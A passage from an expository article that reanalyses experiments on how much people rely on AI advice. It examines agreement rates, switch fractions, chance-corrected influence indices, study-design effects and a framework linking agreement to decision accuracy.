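The formula gives 40.75%, the first figure in the column, for both *k* = 84 and *k* = 22. The larger solutions in all eight rows add up to 599 matches out of 848, or 70.64%. Using the smaller solution in any row would make the total too low, so the larger ones must be the actual counts.

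| Case type | Named features, both intuitions (70 people) | Anonymous features (106 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 90.7% | 75.5% |
| CD | 25.0% | 79.7% |
| EF | 22.1% | 64.6% |
| GH | 83.6% | 62.7% |

The gap between AB and GH remains without the names. It is 12.7 percentage points in the anonymised group, compared with 7.1 among the 70, but the samples are too small to show that removing the names widened it, and agreement on AB and GH was already high among the 70. If we treat the answers as independent, the gap in the anonymised group is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

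The likely reason is that anonymising the features removed intuitions about relevance but not about mechanism. In AB and CD, a high value of the highlighted feature goes with a high predicted income and a low value with a low one. In EF and GH, the relationship is reversed. The anonymised group agreed 77.6% of the time on AB and CD and 63.7% on EF and GH, so many of them probably assumed that a bigger number meant a bigger income. People can assume this without knowing anything about education, age or the labour market, and it may account for some or all of the gap among the 70 as well. We can't tell from their answers to AB and GH, because GH violates both intuitions.

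The paper does not test CD against EF, another comparison in which the predictions are identical. Each explanation fits one intuition and violates the other. The 70 participants who knew what the features meant agreed 35 times out of 140 on CD and 31 out of 140 on EF, a gap of 3 points. The anonymised group, who could judge only the mechanism, agreed 169 times out of 212 on CD and 137 out of 212 on EF, a gap of 15 points. Since the two intuitions would have partly cancelled out among the 70, this gives some support to the view that knowing what the features mean changes how people respond to an explanation, but the support is weak because the 70 rejected most of these predictions whatever the explanation.

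### Agreement without intuition is not necessarily over-reliance

Chen and colleagues conclude from the difference between 70.64% and 54.32% that people without strong intuitions "over-rely on AI predictions". Overreliance usually means accepting wrong advice, but no prediction in this experiment was right or wrong.

The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their own theory. In proving the second theorem, they say that a person with no intuitions about a task does best to follow the model. By that standard the anonymised group agreed too little, because they rejected 29% of the predictions. Their agreement also depended on the highlighting, so they were not following the model blindly. Many may have made little effort, since the study paid five cents for each decision and promised only one more for a correct guess. But the agreement rate does not show whether participants agreed out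 of laziness or because they sensibly recognised that they had nothing to add.

The difference between the groups also depends on which cases the researchers chose. In AB and GH, the prediction matches what a person with both intuitions would predict unaided, and in CD and EF it is the opposite.

| | Named features, both intuitions | Anonymous features |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fits intuition (AB and GH) | 87.1% | 69.1% |
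| Prediction contradicts intuition (CD and EF) | 23.6% | 72.2% |
| All eight cases | 55.4% | 70.6% |

Had the experiment included only AB and GH, the people with intuitions would have been the ones who agreed more, by 18 points. If a share *w* of the cases have predictions that fit intuition, the expected agreement rates are

$$\text{with intuitions: } 0.871w + 0.236(1-w)$$

$$\text{anonymous features: } 0.691w + 0.722(1-w)$$

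These are equal when *w* is about 0.73. The experiment set *w* at 0.5. A model in ordinary use, whose predictions mostly look plausible to people who know the task, could well exceed 0.73, and the same reasoning would then make knowledgeable people the "over-reliant" ones. (The calculation assumes that people would treat each type of case the same way in a different mix. They might not, since a model that rarely surprises people may earn more trust when it does.)

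The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers told the anonymised group that a neural network had combined education, age and many other factors into features A and B, which may have made them seem more informative than age and qualification alone. Only the group with named features had to state their views about income beforehand, which may have encouraged them to apply those views.

The differences within each column are more informative than the difference between the averages. People with intuitions accepted predictions that fitted their expectations far more often than predictions that did not, while people without feature names accepted both kinds at similar rates. This is good evidence that prior knowledge makes people selective, but whether they accept the right predictions depends on how good that knowledge is.

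### Why people agree

Interviews and recordings of people at work can show why they follow or reject a model's advice, which an agreement rate does not measure. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they used a model's advice. Half predicted incomes from census profiles and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Most had experience with machine learning, so they may have been more alert to a model's weaknesses than typical users.

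Each participant answered 16 cases alone and later saw the same cases with the model's predictions and explanations. Half of the cases came with a feature-based explanation, which showed how strongly each attribute or word counted for or against the prediction. The other half came with an example-based explanation, which showed the two most similar training cases, with the model's prediction and the correct answer for each. The researchers deliberately included 6 cases that the model got wrong.

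Participants overrode the model for three kinds of reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer. One, who knew that truck drivers can earn good money, said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction," a disagreement that clearly didn't result from the explanation. Some objected to the explanation, for instance because it gave too little weight to age. Others noticed signs that the prediction was unreliable, such as errors on both similar cases. Participants who had only a weak view of the answer and found nothing obviously wrong with the explanation tended to defer to the model.

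Participants sometimes agreed with the model without being persuaded by its explanation, and an agreement rate does not separate these cases from the rest. With feature-based explanations, participants gave up a correct answer to follow a wrong prediction 18 times. In eight of these cases, they admitted to having little idea of the answer and deferred to the model. In six, they found the explanation agreeable. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, sometimes calling the highlighted words meaningless, but followed the prediction anyway.

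The published counts also allow a direct comparison of agreement with accuracy in the income task, which had two options. Each type of explanation accompanied 104 decisions by 13 people:

| | Feature-based | Example-based |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 65) | 56 | 59 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 39) | 32 | 24 |
| Agreement rate | 85% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 71% |

A researcher who picked the explanation with the higher agreement rate would have picked the one that led to worse decisions. Thirteen people are too few to establish how large the difference is, and Chen, Liao and colleagues call their quantitative analysis exploratory. But the figures show that agreement and accuracy can rank two explanations in opposite orders in a real experiment as well as in an invented example.

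Part of the examples' advantage probably came from the correct answers they showed. In 13 of the 104 decisions in the income task, the model had been wrong on both similar cases. Its current prediction was also wrong in all 13, and participants rejected it in 11. The second theorem doesn't rule out this kind of help, because an explanation that includes correct answers does not come from the model alone.

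## How much of the agreement did the model's advice cause?

In the running example, people's final answers match the model on 86 of 100 cases, but their unaided answers already matched it on 65, so the advice added only 21 matches. Readers can do this subtraction for a published agreement rate only if they know how often people would have matched the model without its advice.

### Matching a model without seeing its predictions

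Two judges who know something about a task will often give the same answer simply because both are right. Suppose a person is right on 65% of two-option cases and a model on 70%, and neither is more likely to err where the other does. They match when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.65 \times 0.70 + 0.35 \times 0.30 = 0.455 + 0.105 = 0.56$$

The running example has the same two accuracies, but unaided answers match the model on 65% of cases because people and the model tend to err on the same ones. They share 15 errors, whereas they would be expected to share 10.5 if their errors were independent. With both accuracies fixed, each additional shared error also adds a case on which both are right, so the number of matches rises by two. Without any advice, the match rate could be anywhere from 35%, if people and the model never erred on the same case, to 95%, if people made all of the model's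 errors and five others.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed 10 datasets on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. They found that unaided people disagreed with the AI on about a third of cases, though the rate varied widely between tasks. When judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and their answers matched on 78% of cases. On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and their answers matched on 51%. If people who saw the AI's predictions agreed with 78% of them, that would be a sign of considerable influence for the hotel reviews but no sign of influence for the book reviews.

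The same data show that people and AI systems find some of the same cases hard. Berger and colleagues took cases where an unaided person disagreed with the AI and looked at a second unaided person's answer. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) points out that many experiments lack this overlap because they use simulated advisers with a preset accuracy. An experimenter who picks the adviser's errors at random will usually get less coincidental agreement than with a real model.

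### Matches kept and disagreements switched

Final agreement has two parts: matches that people keep and disagreements that they resolve in the model's favour. If *m* is the share of unaided answers that match the prediction, *k* is the share of those matches that people keep, and *s* is the switch fraction, then

$$\text{agreement rate} = mk + (1-m)s$$

In the running example, *k* is 1 and the two parts are 0.65 and 0.21.

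*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports both agreement and switching. In the first of its two studies, 260 people predicted incomes, reoffending or the outcomes of speed dates. They answered each case alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right on 70% of cases, and answered again. With several advisers, "agreement" means matching the majority. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that people kept every first answer that matched the advice. It is approximate because the published figures are averages of each participant's percentages.

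| Task | Advisers | Agreement rate | Switch fraction | Implied match before advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 86% | 54% | 70% |
| Income | 5 | 88% | 60% | 70% |
| Reoffending | 1 | 80% | 33% | 70% |
| Reoffending | 5 | 85% | 40% | 75% |
| Dating | 1 | 82% | 43% | 68% |
| Dating | 5 | 79% | 40% | 65% |

The first row is close to the running example. In the reoffending task, agreement rose significantly, from 80% with one adviser to 85% with five. Tsuchiya and Baba do not call this greater reliance, because no other measure rose significantly. The decomposition partly supports them. People's first answers seem to have matched the majority of five advisers more often than a single adviser, which alone would have raised agreement to about 83%. The other two percentage points come from the rise in switching. That rise may be due to chance, but each group had fewer than 30 people, so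 the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Comparisons between easy and hard cases have the same problem. When three advisers gave unanimous advice about an income, people agreed with it 97% of the time, against 73% when the advisers were split. They also switched to the advice more often when it was unanimous (84% against 44%). But the same arithmetic suggests that people's first answers already matched the advice in about 81% of unanimous cases and 52% of split ones, so agreement differed widely before anyone saw the advice.

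### What a correction for chance repairs

Some researchers replace raw agreement with a chance-corrected score such as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if each judge gave each answer as often as they actually do, but without regard to the case. Suppose a person and a model each call 90% of hotel reviews genuine, at random. They match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of reviews, but kappa is zero.

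Kappa removes the agreement that arises because both judges favour the same answer, but not the agreement that arises because both are good at the task. Two judges who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors and two equally common answers, match on 90.5% of cases and have a kappa of 0.81, even if neither has seen the other's answers.

If both answers are equally common in the running example, kappa is 0.72 for the final answers and 0.30 for the unaided ones. A researcher who reports only the 0.72 has corrected for chance agreement but not for agreement that would have occurred without the advice. To correct for both, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues define an influence index in *Under what influence* (2026) as the chance-corrected agreement between people and AI after the advice minus that agreement before it. They suggest measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which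 is closely related to kappa. With kappa, the index for the running example is 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42.

The index depends on how often people initially disagreed with the AI as well as on how readily they switched. In the example, initial agreement was 0.30, so the index could not have exceeded 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Dividing the index, 0.42, by this maximum gives the switch fraction, 0.6. Two groups that switch equally readily will therefore get different scores if one agreed with the AI more to begin with.

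Campagner and colleagues applied the index to four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer.

| Study | Agreement rate | Decisions changed to the AI's answer, as a share of all decisions | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

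The endoscopy study had the highest agreement rate, but the AI's advice had less than half as much influence there as in the X-ray study. The X-ray result comes from only seven orthopaedists, who each judged 12 images. In the MRI study, radiologists were right 79% of the time alone and the AI was right 80% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 67% of scans if their errors were independent. The final agreement rate was 71%, which is barely higher.

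The zero for MRI is probably a little too low, because the index was between 0.04 and 0.15 in all four groups when Campagner and colleagues split the MRI results by the radiologists' expertise and the type of advice. Either way, the influence was small. The index also counts a move towards wrong advice the same as a move towards right advice, so 0.27 does not mean that diagnoses improved.

### Observing the unaided answer or borrowing it from others

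All these calculations require the unaided match rate. A sequential design measures it directly, and the researcher can also see who switched, on which cases, and whether anyone abandoned an answer that already matched the model's.

Some people would change their answers on a second look even without advice. In one study that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, endoscopists diagnosed 504 lesions from video, then diagnosed them again with an AI's help at least two weeks later. Doctors are not perfectly consistent, so some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. With only two options, anyone who changes an answer that differed from the prediction ends up agreeing with it, whatever the reason. A control group that answers twice without advice would show how often this happens.

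In a concurrent design, the baseline comes from a separate unaided group. If a researcher assigns people to the two groups at random, the difference in their agreement rates is the net effect of the advice. With 65% agreement in the unaided group and 86% in the advised group, the estimated switch fraction is

$$\frac{0.86 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} = 0.60$$

In the Dane County trial, the advice raised agreement from 69.9% to 75.5%, so the same calculation gives about 19%. The calculation assumes that nobody moves away from the advice. If 24 people in 100 moved towards it and three moved away, the agreement rate would still rise by 21 points.

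Berger and colleagues make this calculation separately for each case. The potential for change is the share of the unaided group that disagreed with the AI, and the actual change is the difference in agreement between the two groups. If 40% of unaided people and 70% of advised people give the AI's answer, the actual change is 30 points out of a possible 60, an acceptance rate of 50%. They then average the rates over all cases. The separate rates show where advice had an effect, but each depends on only a few people.

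One of their rules makes this problem worse. They record a case's acceptance rate as zero if advised people agree with the AI less than unaided people do, or if every unaided person already agreed. About five unaided and five advised people judged each hotel review. Suppose everyone chose between the two answers by tossing a coin, so the advice had no effect. By chance, the advised group would agree more on some reviews and less on others. Because the rule keeps the increases but counts the decreases as zero, the average acceptance rate would be about 19%. Pooling the cases before dividing, as in the calculation above, largely avoids this bias.

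### Inferring the unaided answer

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, wanted to measure each person's reliance in a concurrent design. They built a cognitive model, a set of equations describing how a person arrives at an answer, and fitted it to data from an experiment in which 60 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "dog" or "oven". Each person classified 64 images alone and 192 with an image classifier's predictions on display. Each person worked with one of three classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate.

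The cognitive model has five parts:

1. The answers that people gave alone provide estimates of each person's ability, *a*, and each image's difficulty, *d*. These determine θ, the chance that a given person would classify a given image correctly without help:

$$\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = s\,a - d$$

where *s* is how sharply the image separates able people from less able ones. (It is not the switch fraction here.)

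2. A person who gets an image wrong is equally likely to choose any of the 15 wrong categories.
3. A person's confidence (low, medium or high) tends to rise with θ, but with some noise.
4. When advice is on display, the person first forms an answer that nobody observes. If it matches the advice, they keep it. Otherwise they switch to the advice with probability α.
5. The value of α depends on the person's confidence, the classifier's confidence and which classifier it is. Estimates for each person draw partly on the rest of the group, because one person supplies few answers for any given combination.

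When the classifier is right, the chance that the final answer matches it is

$$\theta + (1-\theta)\alpha$$

This is the same decomposition of agreement, applied to one person and one image. If someone would have been right 60% of the time alone but matches correct advice 80% of the time, α is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Tejeda and colleagues first estimated the unaided answers and confidence levels, then treated the most probable ones as observed when estimating α. This simplifies the calculation but ignores the uncertainty in those estimates.

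To check the results, the researchers ran a sequential version with 75 other people and counted actual switches. Both experiments showed the same pattern: people took advice more often when they were unsure, when the classifier was confident and when it was more accurate overall. The estimates matched this pattern better than they matched the exact rates, which differed somewhat between the experiments. On answers held back from the fitting, the cognitive model somewhat underestimated how much the advice improved accuracy. Because different people took part in the two experiments, the researchers could not compare a person's inferred reliance with that person's own switches.

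The method saves participants from answering every case twice, but the researcher still needs some unaided answers from the same people and the correct answer to every case. The second assumption is also doubtful, since people and classifiers may both mistake a blurred dog for a cat. Suppose the classifier gets an image wrong, and a person working alone has a 60% chance of classifying it correctly and a 20% chance of making the same error as the classifier. They would match the classifier's prediction 20% of the time even if they ignored it. Under the cognitive model, coincidental matches would occur only 2.7% of the time (0.4/15), so a researcher would infer that the person switches to the advice 18% of the time. Shared errors can therefore look like reliance here too, although Tejeda and colleagues note that one could extend the model to allow for people's preferences among the categories.

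### Does answering first change what people do?

The main objection to sequential designs is that people who have committed to an answer may defend it. The best evidence comes from a radiology study. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) reports that people who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

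If committing to an answer lowered the switch fraction in the running example from 60% to 40%, final agreement would fall from 86% to 79%. A sequential study would then measure how people respond to advice after committing themselves, but it would underestimate the influence of the same advice in a clinic where the prediction appears along with the scan.

Confidence may be part of the reason. In the 206 trials in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, higher confidence in the first answer went with lower odds of switching (odds ratio 0.58). This doesn't show that recording an answer makes people more stubborn, since they may have felt just as confident without recording it.

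Other evidence is mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes an experiment in which whether people answered before or after seeing the advice made no significant difference to accuracy, but those who answered first were 65% more likely to revise their answers. This does not necessarily contradict the radiology result, because people who see the advice first can take it into account in their first answer, which leaves them less to revise. A count of revisions therefore cannot show which order gives the advice more influence.

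Tejeda and colleagues found similar accuracy in their two experiments: 57%, 62% and 68% with the three classifiers in the concurrent design, and 56%, 61% and 65% in the sequential one. They conclude that the choice of design makes no important difference to how people rely on advice. Accuracy is weak evidence for this, because it can stay the same while agreement changes. The similar patterns of switching are better evidence, but in the concurrent design those patterns are estimates from the cognitive model. Steyvers and Kumar find no consensus in their review. One study suggests that answering before seeing the advice improves accuracy, while others found no difference.

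The order of information can matter even when the advice is only a summary. *First Impressions* (2026) found that people agreed more with AI summaries of product reviews when they saw the summaries before the reviews. When people had already read the reviews, the summaries often did not change their opinions. The experiment varied whether people saw the summary before or after the reviews, so it supports a general effect of order more than a specific effect of committing to an answer.

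### Agreement on earlier cases increases later reliance

The decomposition treats unaided matches as ones the model did not cause. But people notice when a model agrees with them, and this can change how they respond to its later advice. Lu and Yin tested this in an experiment in which 301 people predicted the outcomes of 30 speed dates without being told whether they or the model were right.

The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt sure about. Each participant saw one of three models, which gave the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three were right on 70% of them. To lower a model's agreement with people without changing its accuracy, the researchers reversed its predictions in pairs, one on a case that most people got right and one on a case that most people got wrong. On the last 10 cases, which people felt unsure about, all three models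 made the same predictions.

People followed the model more on those last 10 cases if they had seen it agree with them more often. Both the agreement rate (p = 0.027) and the switch fraction (p = 0.006) differed significantly between the groups. The increase appeared whether the model was right or wrong. People also rated the model that agreed with them most as more accurate and more competent, though it was no more accurate than the others. Agreement may also make people less critical. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less.

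A model that shares people's mistakes could therefore influence them more than an equally accurate model that makes different mistakes, although people could learn more from the second. When people's unaided answers often match the model's on early cases, this can also lead them to switch to its answers on later ones, so the 65 and the 21 in the running example may not be entirely separate.

The effect of agreement on reliance depends on what else people know. In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Those told 80% then relied on the model more, and how often it had agreed with participants no longer had a significant effect. In a third experiment, again without feedback, disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about made people rely on it less later, but only if they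 had also felt sure about the cases where they agreed with it.

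## Do decisions improve when agreement rises?

Even when advice clearly causes a rise in agreement, decisions may be no better for it, because people may accept more wrong predictions as well as more right ones. In a task with two options, each additional right prediction that people accept turns an error into a correct answer, and each additional wrong one does the reverse. With both counted as shares of all cases,

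$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{extra right predictions accepted} - \text{extra wrong predictions accepted}$$

In the lending pilot described in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, people who saw an explanation agreed with the model more often but were no more accurate. The 121 participants decided on 12 loan applications with advice from a model that was right on eight of them. Some also saw the model's predicted financial return for each option. They accepted about 84% of the right recommendations and 71% of the wrong ones, compared with 80% and 62% among people who saw no explanation. Agreement was therefore about 80% instead of 74%. Accuracy was 66% in both groups because the gains from accepting more right recommendations and the losses from accepting more wrong ones roughly cancelled out. The experiment was too small to establish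 that the differences in acceptance were real.

In the running example, people who see Explanation A switch to the model's answer on 12 of the 20 disagreements where it is right and 9 of the 15 where it is wrong. Suppose a second group sees the same predictions with Explanation B and switches on 16 of the 20 and 5 of the 15. Both groups switch 21 times, so both have a switch fraction of 60% and an agreement rate of 86%. But the first group gets 68 of the 100 cases right, and the second gets 76.

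### Splitting agreement into right and wrong

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out how agreement and accuracy constrain each other. They divide decisions into four groups, each expressed as a share of all decisions:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the prediction | Correct adherence | Wrong adherence |
| Person rejects the prediction | Wrong override | Correct override |

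"Adherence" here is simply agreement, whether or not the advice caused it. Three familiar quantities are sums of these shares:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \text{correct adherence} + \text{wrong adherence}$$

$$\text{model accuracy} = \text{correct adherence} + \text{wrong overrides}$$

$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{correct adherence} + \text{correct overrides}$$

For the two explanations, the shares are:

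| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct adherence | 62% | 66% |
| Wrong adherence | 24% | 20% |
| Wrong overrides | 8% | 4% |
| Correct overrides | 6% | 10% |
| Agreement rate | 86% | 86% |
| Final accuracy | 68% | 76% |

Many papers report agreement, model accuracy and final accuracy but not the four shares. Readers can recover them. Adding the three reported figures counts correct adherence three times and everything else once, and the four shares add up to 1, so

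$$\text{correct adherence} = \frac{\text{agreement rate} + \text{model accuracy} + \text{final accuracy} - 1}{2}$$

For Explanation A this gives (0.86 + 0.70 + 0.68 − 1)/2 = 0.62, and the other shares follow by subtraction.

### What each agreement rate allows

Let *a* be the agreement rate, *p* the model's accuracy and *c* the share of correct adherence. Rearranging the last formula gives

$$\text{final accuracy} = 1 - a - p + 2c$$

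If we know only *a* and *p*, then *c* can still vary. It cannot exceed *a*, because people cannot follow more right predictions than they follow altogether, and it cannot exceed *p*, because the model makes no more right predictions than that. There is also a lower limit. If people follow more predictions than the model gets wrong, some of those they follow must be right. Schoeffer and colleagues work out the resulting range in three cases, which a single line can express:

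$$|a + p - 1| \;\le\; \text{final accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - |a - p|$$

They illustrate it with ten decisions and a model that is right on seven. A person who follows seven of the model's predictions always has 70% agreement, but their score depends on which seven they follow. If all seven are right, the person scores 100%. If one is wrong, the person has also rejected a right prediction, and the two errors lower the score to 80%. Following two wrong predictions lowers it to 60%, and following all three lowers it to 40%.

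In the running example, agreement of 86% is compatible with any accuracy from 56% to 84%. The range narrows as agreement approaches 100%, because people who reject almost none of the model's answers must be about as accurate as the model. With the same model and agreement of 98%, accuracy must be between 68% and 72%.

The bounds also show when a person can outperform the model. More than half of the person's overrides must be correct, and an override can be correct only when the model is wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time is wrong in only 10% of cases, so anyone who rejects 20% or more of its predictions cannot beat it. In general, agreement must exceed 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the model's accuracy. Above that level, improvement on the model is possible unless agreement reaches 100%.

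Researchers often treat accuracy above the model's as evidence of complementarity, but in a small experiment it can be due to luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a model is right on seven of ten cases, a person who follows seven of its predictions at random has an 18% chance of scoring above 70%. The problem can remain with more cases. If a model is right on 60 of 100 cases and a person follows 95 of its predictions at random, the person has a 31% chance of beating the model, because three correct overrides out of five are enough. Luck is a poor explanation for the result under Explanation B, where 10 of 14 overrides were correct. If one person had judged all 100 cases, the chance of doing that well at random would be less than one in a thousand.

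### More agreement without better judgement

People with no discernment, who accept right and wrong predictions at the same rate *a*, were right half the time in the earlier example, where half the predictions were wrong. For a model of any accuracy *p*, their expected accuracy is

$$ap + (1-a)(1-p) = (1-p) + (2p-1)a$$

If the model is right more than half the time, 2*p* − 1 is positive and accuracy rises with agreement. It never passes *p*, which it reaches only when people accept everything. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the formula and the bounds give:

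| Agreement rate | Lowest possible accuracy | Expected with no discernment | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 86% | 56% | 64% | 84% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An explanation can raise accuracy merely by making people agree with the model more often, and the effect is larger when the model is more accurate. On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where the model was right 87% of the time, ten extra percentage points of indiscriminate agreement would add more than seven points of accuracy. Lai and Tan found that explanations raised accuracy on this task. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, caution that a gain after people see explanations may come solely from greater agreement with an accurate model.

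Anyone who wants better decisions has reason to welcome such a gain, but an organisation would do at least as well by letting the model decide alone.

Explanation A produces a gain of this kind. People who see it switch to the model's answer in 60% of disagreements, whether the model is right or wrong. Their accuracy still rises from 65% unaided to 68%, because the model is right in most disagreements. People who see Explanation B switch 80% of the time when the model is right and 33% of the time when it is wrong. Their accuracy rises to 76%, which is also higher than the model's 70%.

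Two interventions can lead to the same accuracy even if they differ in how often people agree with the model and how well people tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, people start by accepting half the predictions of a 70% accurate model at random, and are right half the time. One intervention lowers agreement to 30%, and people accept only correct predictions. Another raises agreement to 90%, but the predictions people still reject are all correct. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, although people are as selective as they can be at 30% agreement after the first intervention and would be more accurate after the second if they accepted every prediction.

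### A score for the quality of reliance

To compare people who agree with a model at different rates, Schoeffer and colleagues define a score, *Q*, which locates accuracy within the range that the agreement rate allows:

$$Q = \frac{\text{final accuracy} - \text{lowest possible accuracy}}{\text{highest possible accuracy} - \text{lowest possible accuracy}}$$

A score of 1 is the best possible result at that agreement rate, and 0 is the worst. Explanation A scores (68 − 56)/(84 − 56) = 0.43, and Explanation B scores (76 − 56)/(84 − 56) = 0.71.

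The score ranks the two explanations correctly, but it is easy to misread. Working through the formula shows that *Q* is a simple proportion, and that which proportion it is depends on the agreement rate:

| Agreement rate | What *Q* equals | Expected *Q* with no discernment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 − *p* | Share of accepted predictions that are right | *p* |
| Between 1 − *p* and *p* | Share of wrong predictions that people reject | 1 − *a* |
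| Above *p* | Share of rejected predictions that are wrong | 1 − *p* |

In the running example, agreement is higher than the model's accuracy, so *Q* is the share of overrides that are correct. That share is 6 of 14 (0.43) for Explanation A and 10 of 14 (0.71) for Explanation B. People who rejected predictions at random would score 0.30, so both groups scored above chance. A reader who assumed that chance was 0.5 would wrongly conclude that people who saw Explanation A scored below it.

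*Q* depends on the model's accuracy, which helps determine both ends of the range. Schoeffer and colleagues are mistaken when they state that it does not, and that *Q* therefore allows comparisons between studies. Agreement of 86% and final accuracy of 76% give a *Q* of 0.71 when the model is right 70% of the time, but 0.36 when it is right 80% of the time. A low score may mean that the model made few errors for people to catch. Comparisons are safer between groups that saw the same predictions, but even then *Q* can rest on very few decisions, because it describes only the predictions that people rejected, which are 2% of the total when agreement is 98%.

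### Two experiments reanalysed

Schoeffer and colleagues apply the framework to published experiments, including one from *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021). Participants predicted whether defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. Some saw static explanations, which coloured each attribute according to whether it counted for or against a violation. Others saw interactive explanations, which also let them change a defendant's attributes and see how the model's prediction changed. The reanalysis covers only defendants aged 25 or over, the age group on which Liu and colleagues had trained the model. The model was right on about 67% of these cases.

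In the second experiment, by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. They all saw the same predictions from a model, which was right on eight of the biographies. One group saw only the predictions, another also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "phd", and a third also saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband".

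The acceptance rates below follow from the four shares that Schoeffer and colleagues calculated.

| Experiment and explanation | Agreement rate | Final accuracy | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, static | 85.9% | 61.5% | 85% | 87% | 0.29 |
| Defendants, interactive | 87.9% | 60.7% | 86% | 92% | 0.22 |
| Occupations, none | 59.6% | 59.5% | 67% | 50% | 0.53 |
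| Occupations, job-related words | 61.0% | 56.9% | 66% | 55% | 0.50 |
| Occupations, gendered words | 56.5% | 58.0% | 63% | 48% | 0.52 |

People judging defendants accepted wrong predictions at least as often as right ones, and both values of *Q* are slightly below the 0.33 expected from random overrides. Agreement was nearly 90%, but this does not show that the model helped much, since people without assistance were right 60.9% of the time. Participants who saw interactive explanations were more likely than those who saw static ones to call the assistance useful, but their decisions were no more accurate.

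Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that these participants relied on the model too much, because their agreement rate exceeded the model's accuracy of 67%. They call an agreement rate equal to the model's accuracy "optimal", because people can score 100% only at that rate. Aiming for that rate would be harmful for people who cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones. If the participants had cut their agreement to 67% by rejecting more predictions at random, their expected accuracy would have fallen to about 56%, whereas accepting every prediction would have made them right 67% of the time.

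In the occupation experiment, people in every group showed some discernment (*Q* was above the roughly 0.43 expected by chance), but the explanations did not improve it. People agreed with the model slightly more when the explanation showed job-related words and slightly less when it showed gendered words. Accuracy was highest without any explanation, though the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Gendered words brought agreement close to the supposed optimum of 57%, partly because people rejected more correct predictions (p = 0.012).

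### Where the framework fits poorly

The bounds assume two options. With more, people can reject a wrong prediction and still be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who rejected an incorrect AI suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. Accepting wrong advice may also reduce accuracy less in such tasks, since some people would have been wrong without it. Agreement, model accuracy and final accuracy don't determine the four shares when there are more than two options, so researchers have to count acceptances of correct and incorrect predictions directly.

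The framework also assumes that the model is right more than half the time. This is usually true overall, but may not be for the cases in an experiment or the hardest cases in practice. In the same 2026 experiment, the AI was right on only 46 of 122 low-confidence items. In a two-option task, agreeing indiscriminately with a model that is wrong this often would make decisions worse.

Schoeffer and colleagues designed the framework for concurrent studies, so it does not use unaided answers. It can show that people accepted right predictions more often than wrong ones, but not whether the advice or the explanation contributed to that difference. The unaided answers of people who see Explanation A already matched 71% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones. These people end up accepting 89% of the right predictions and 80% of the wrong ones, which looks like modest discernment, even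 though switching made them no more selective.

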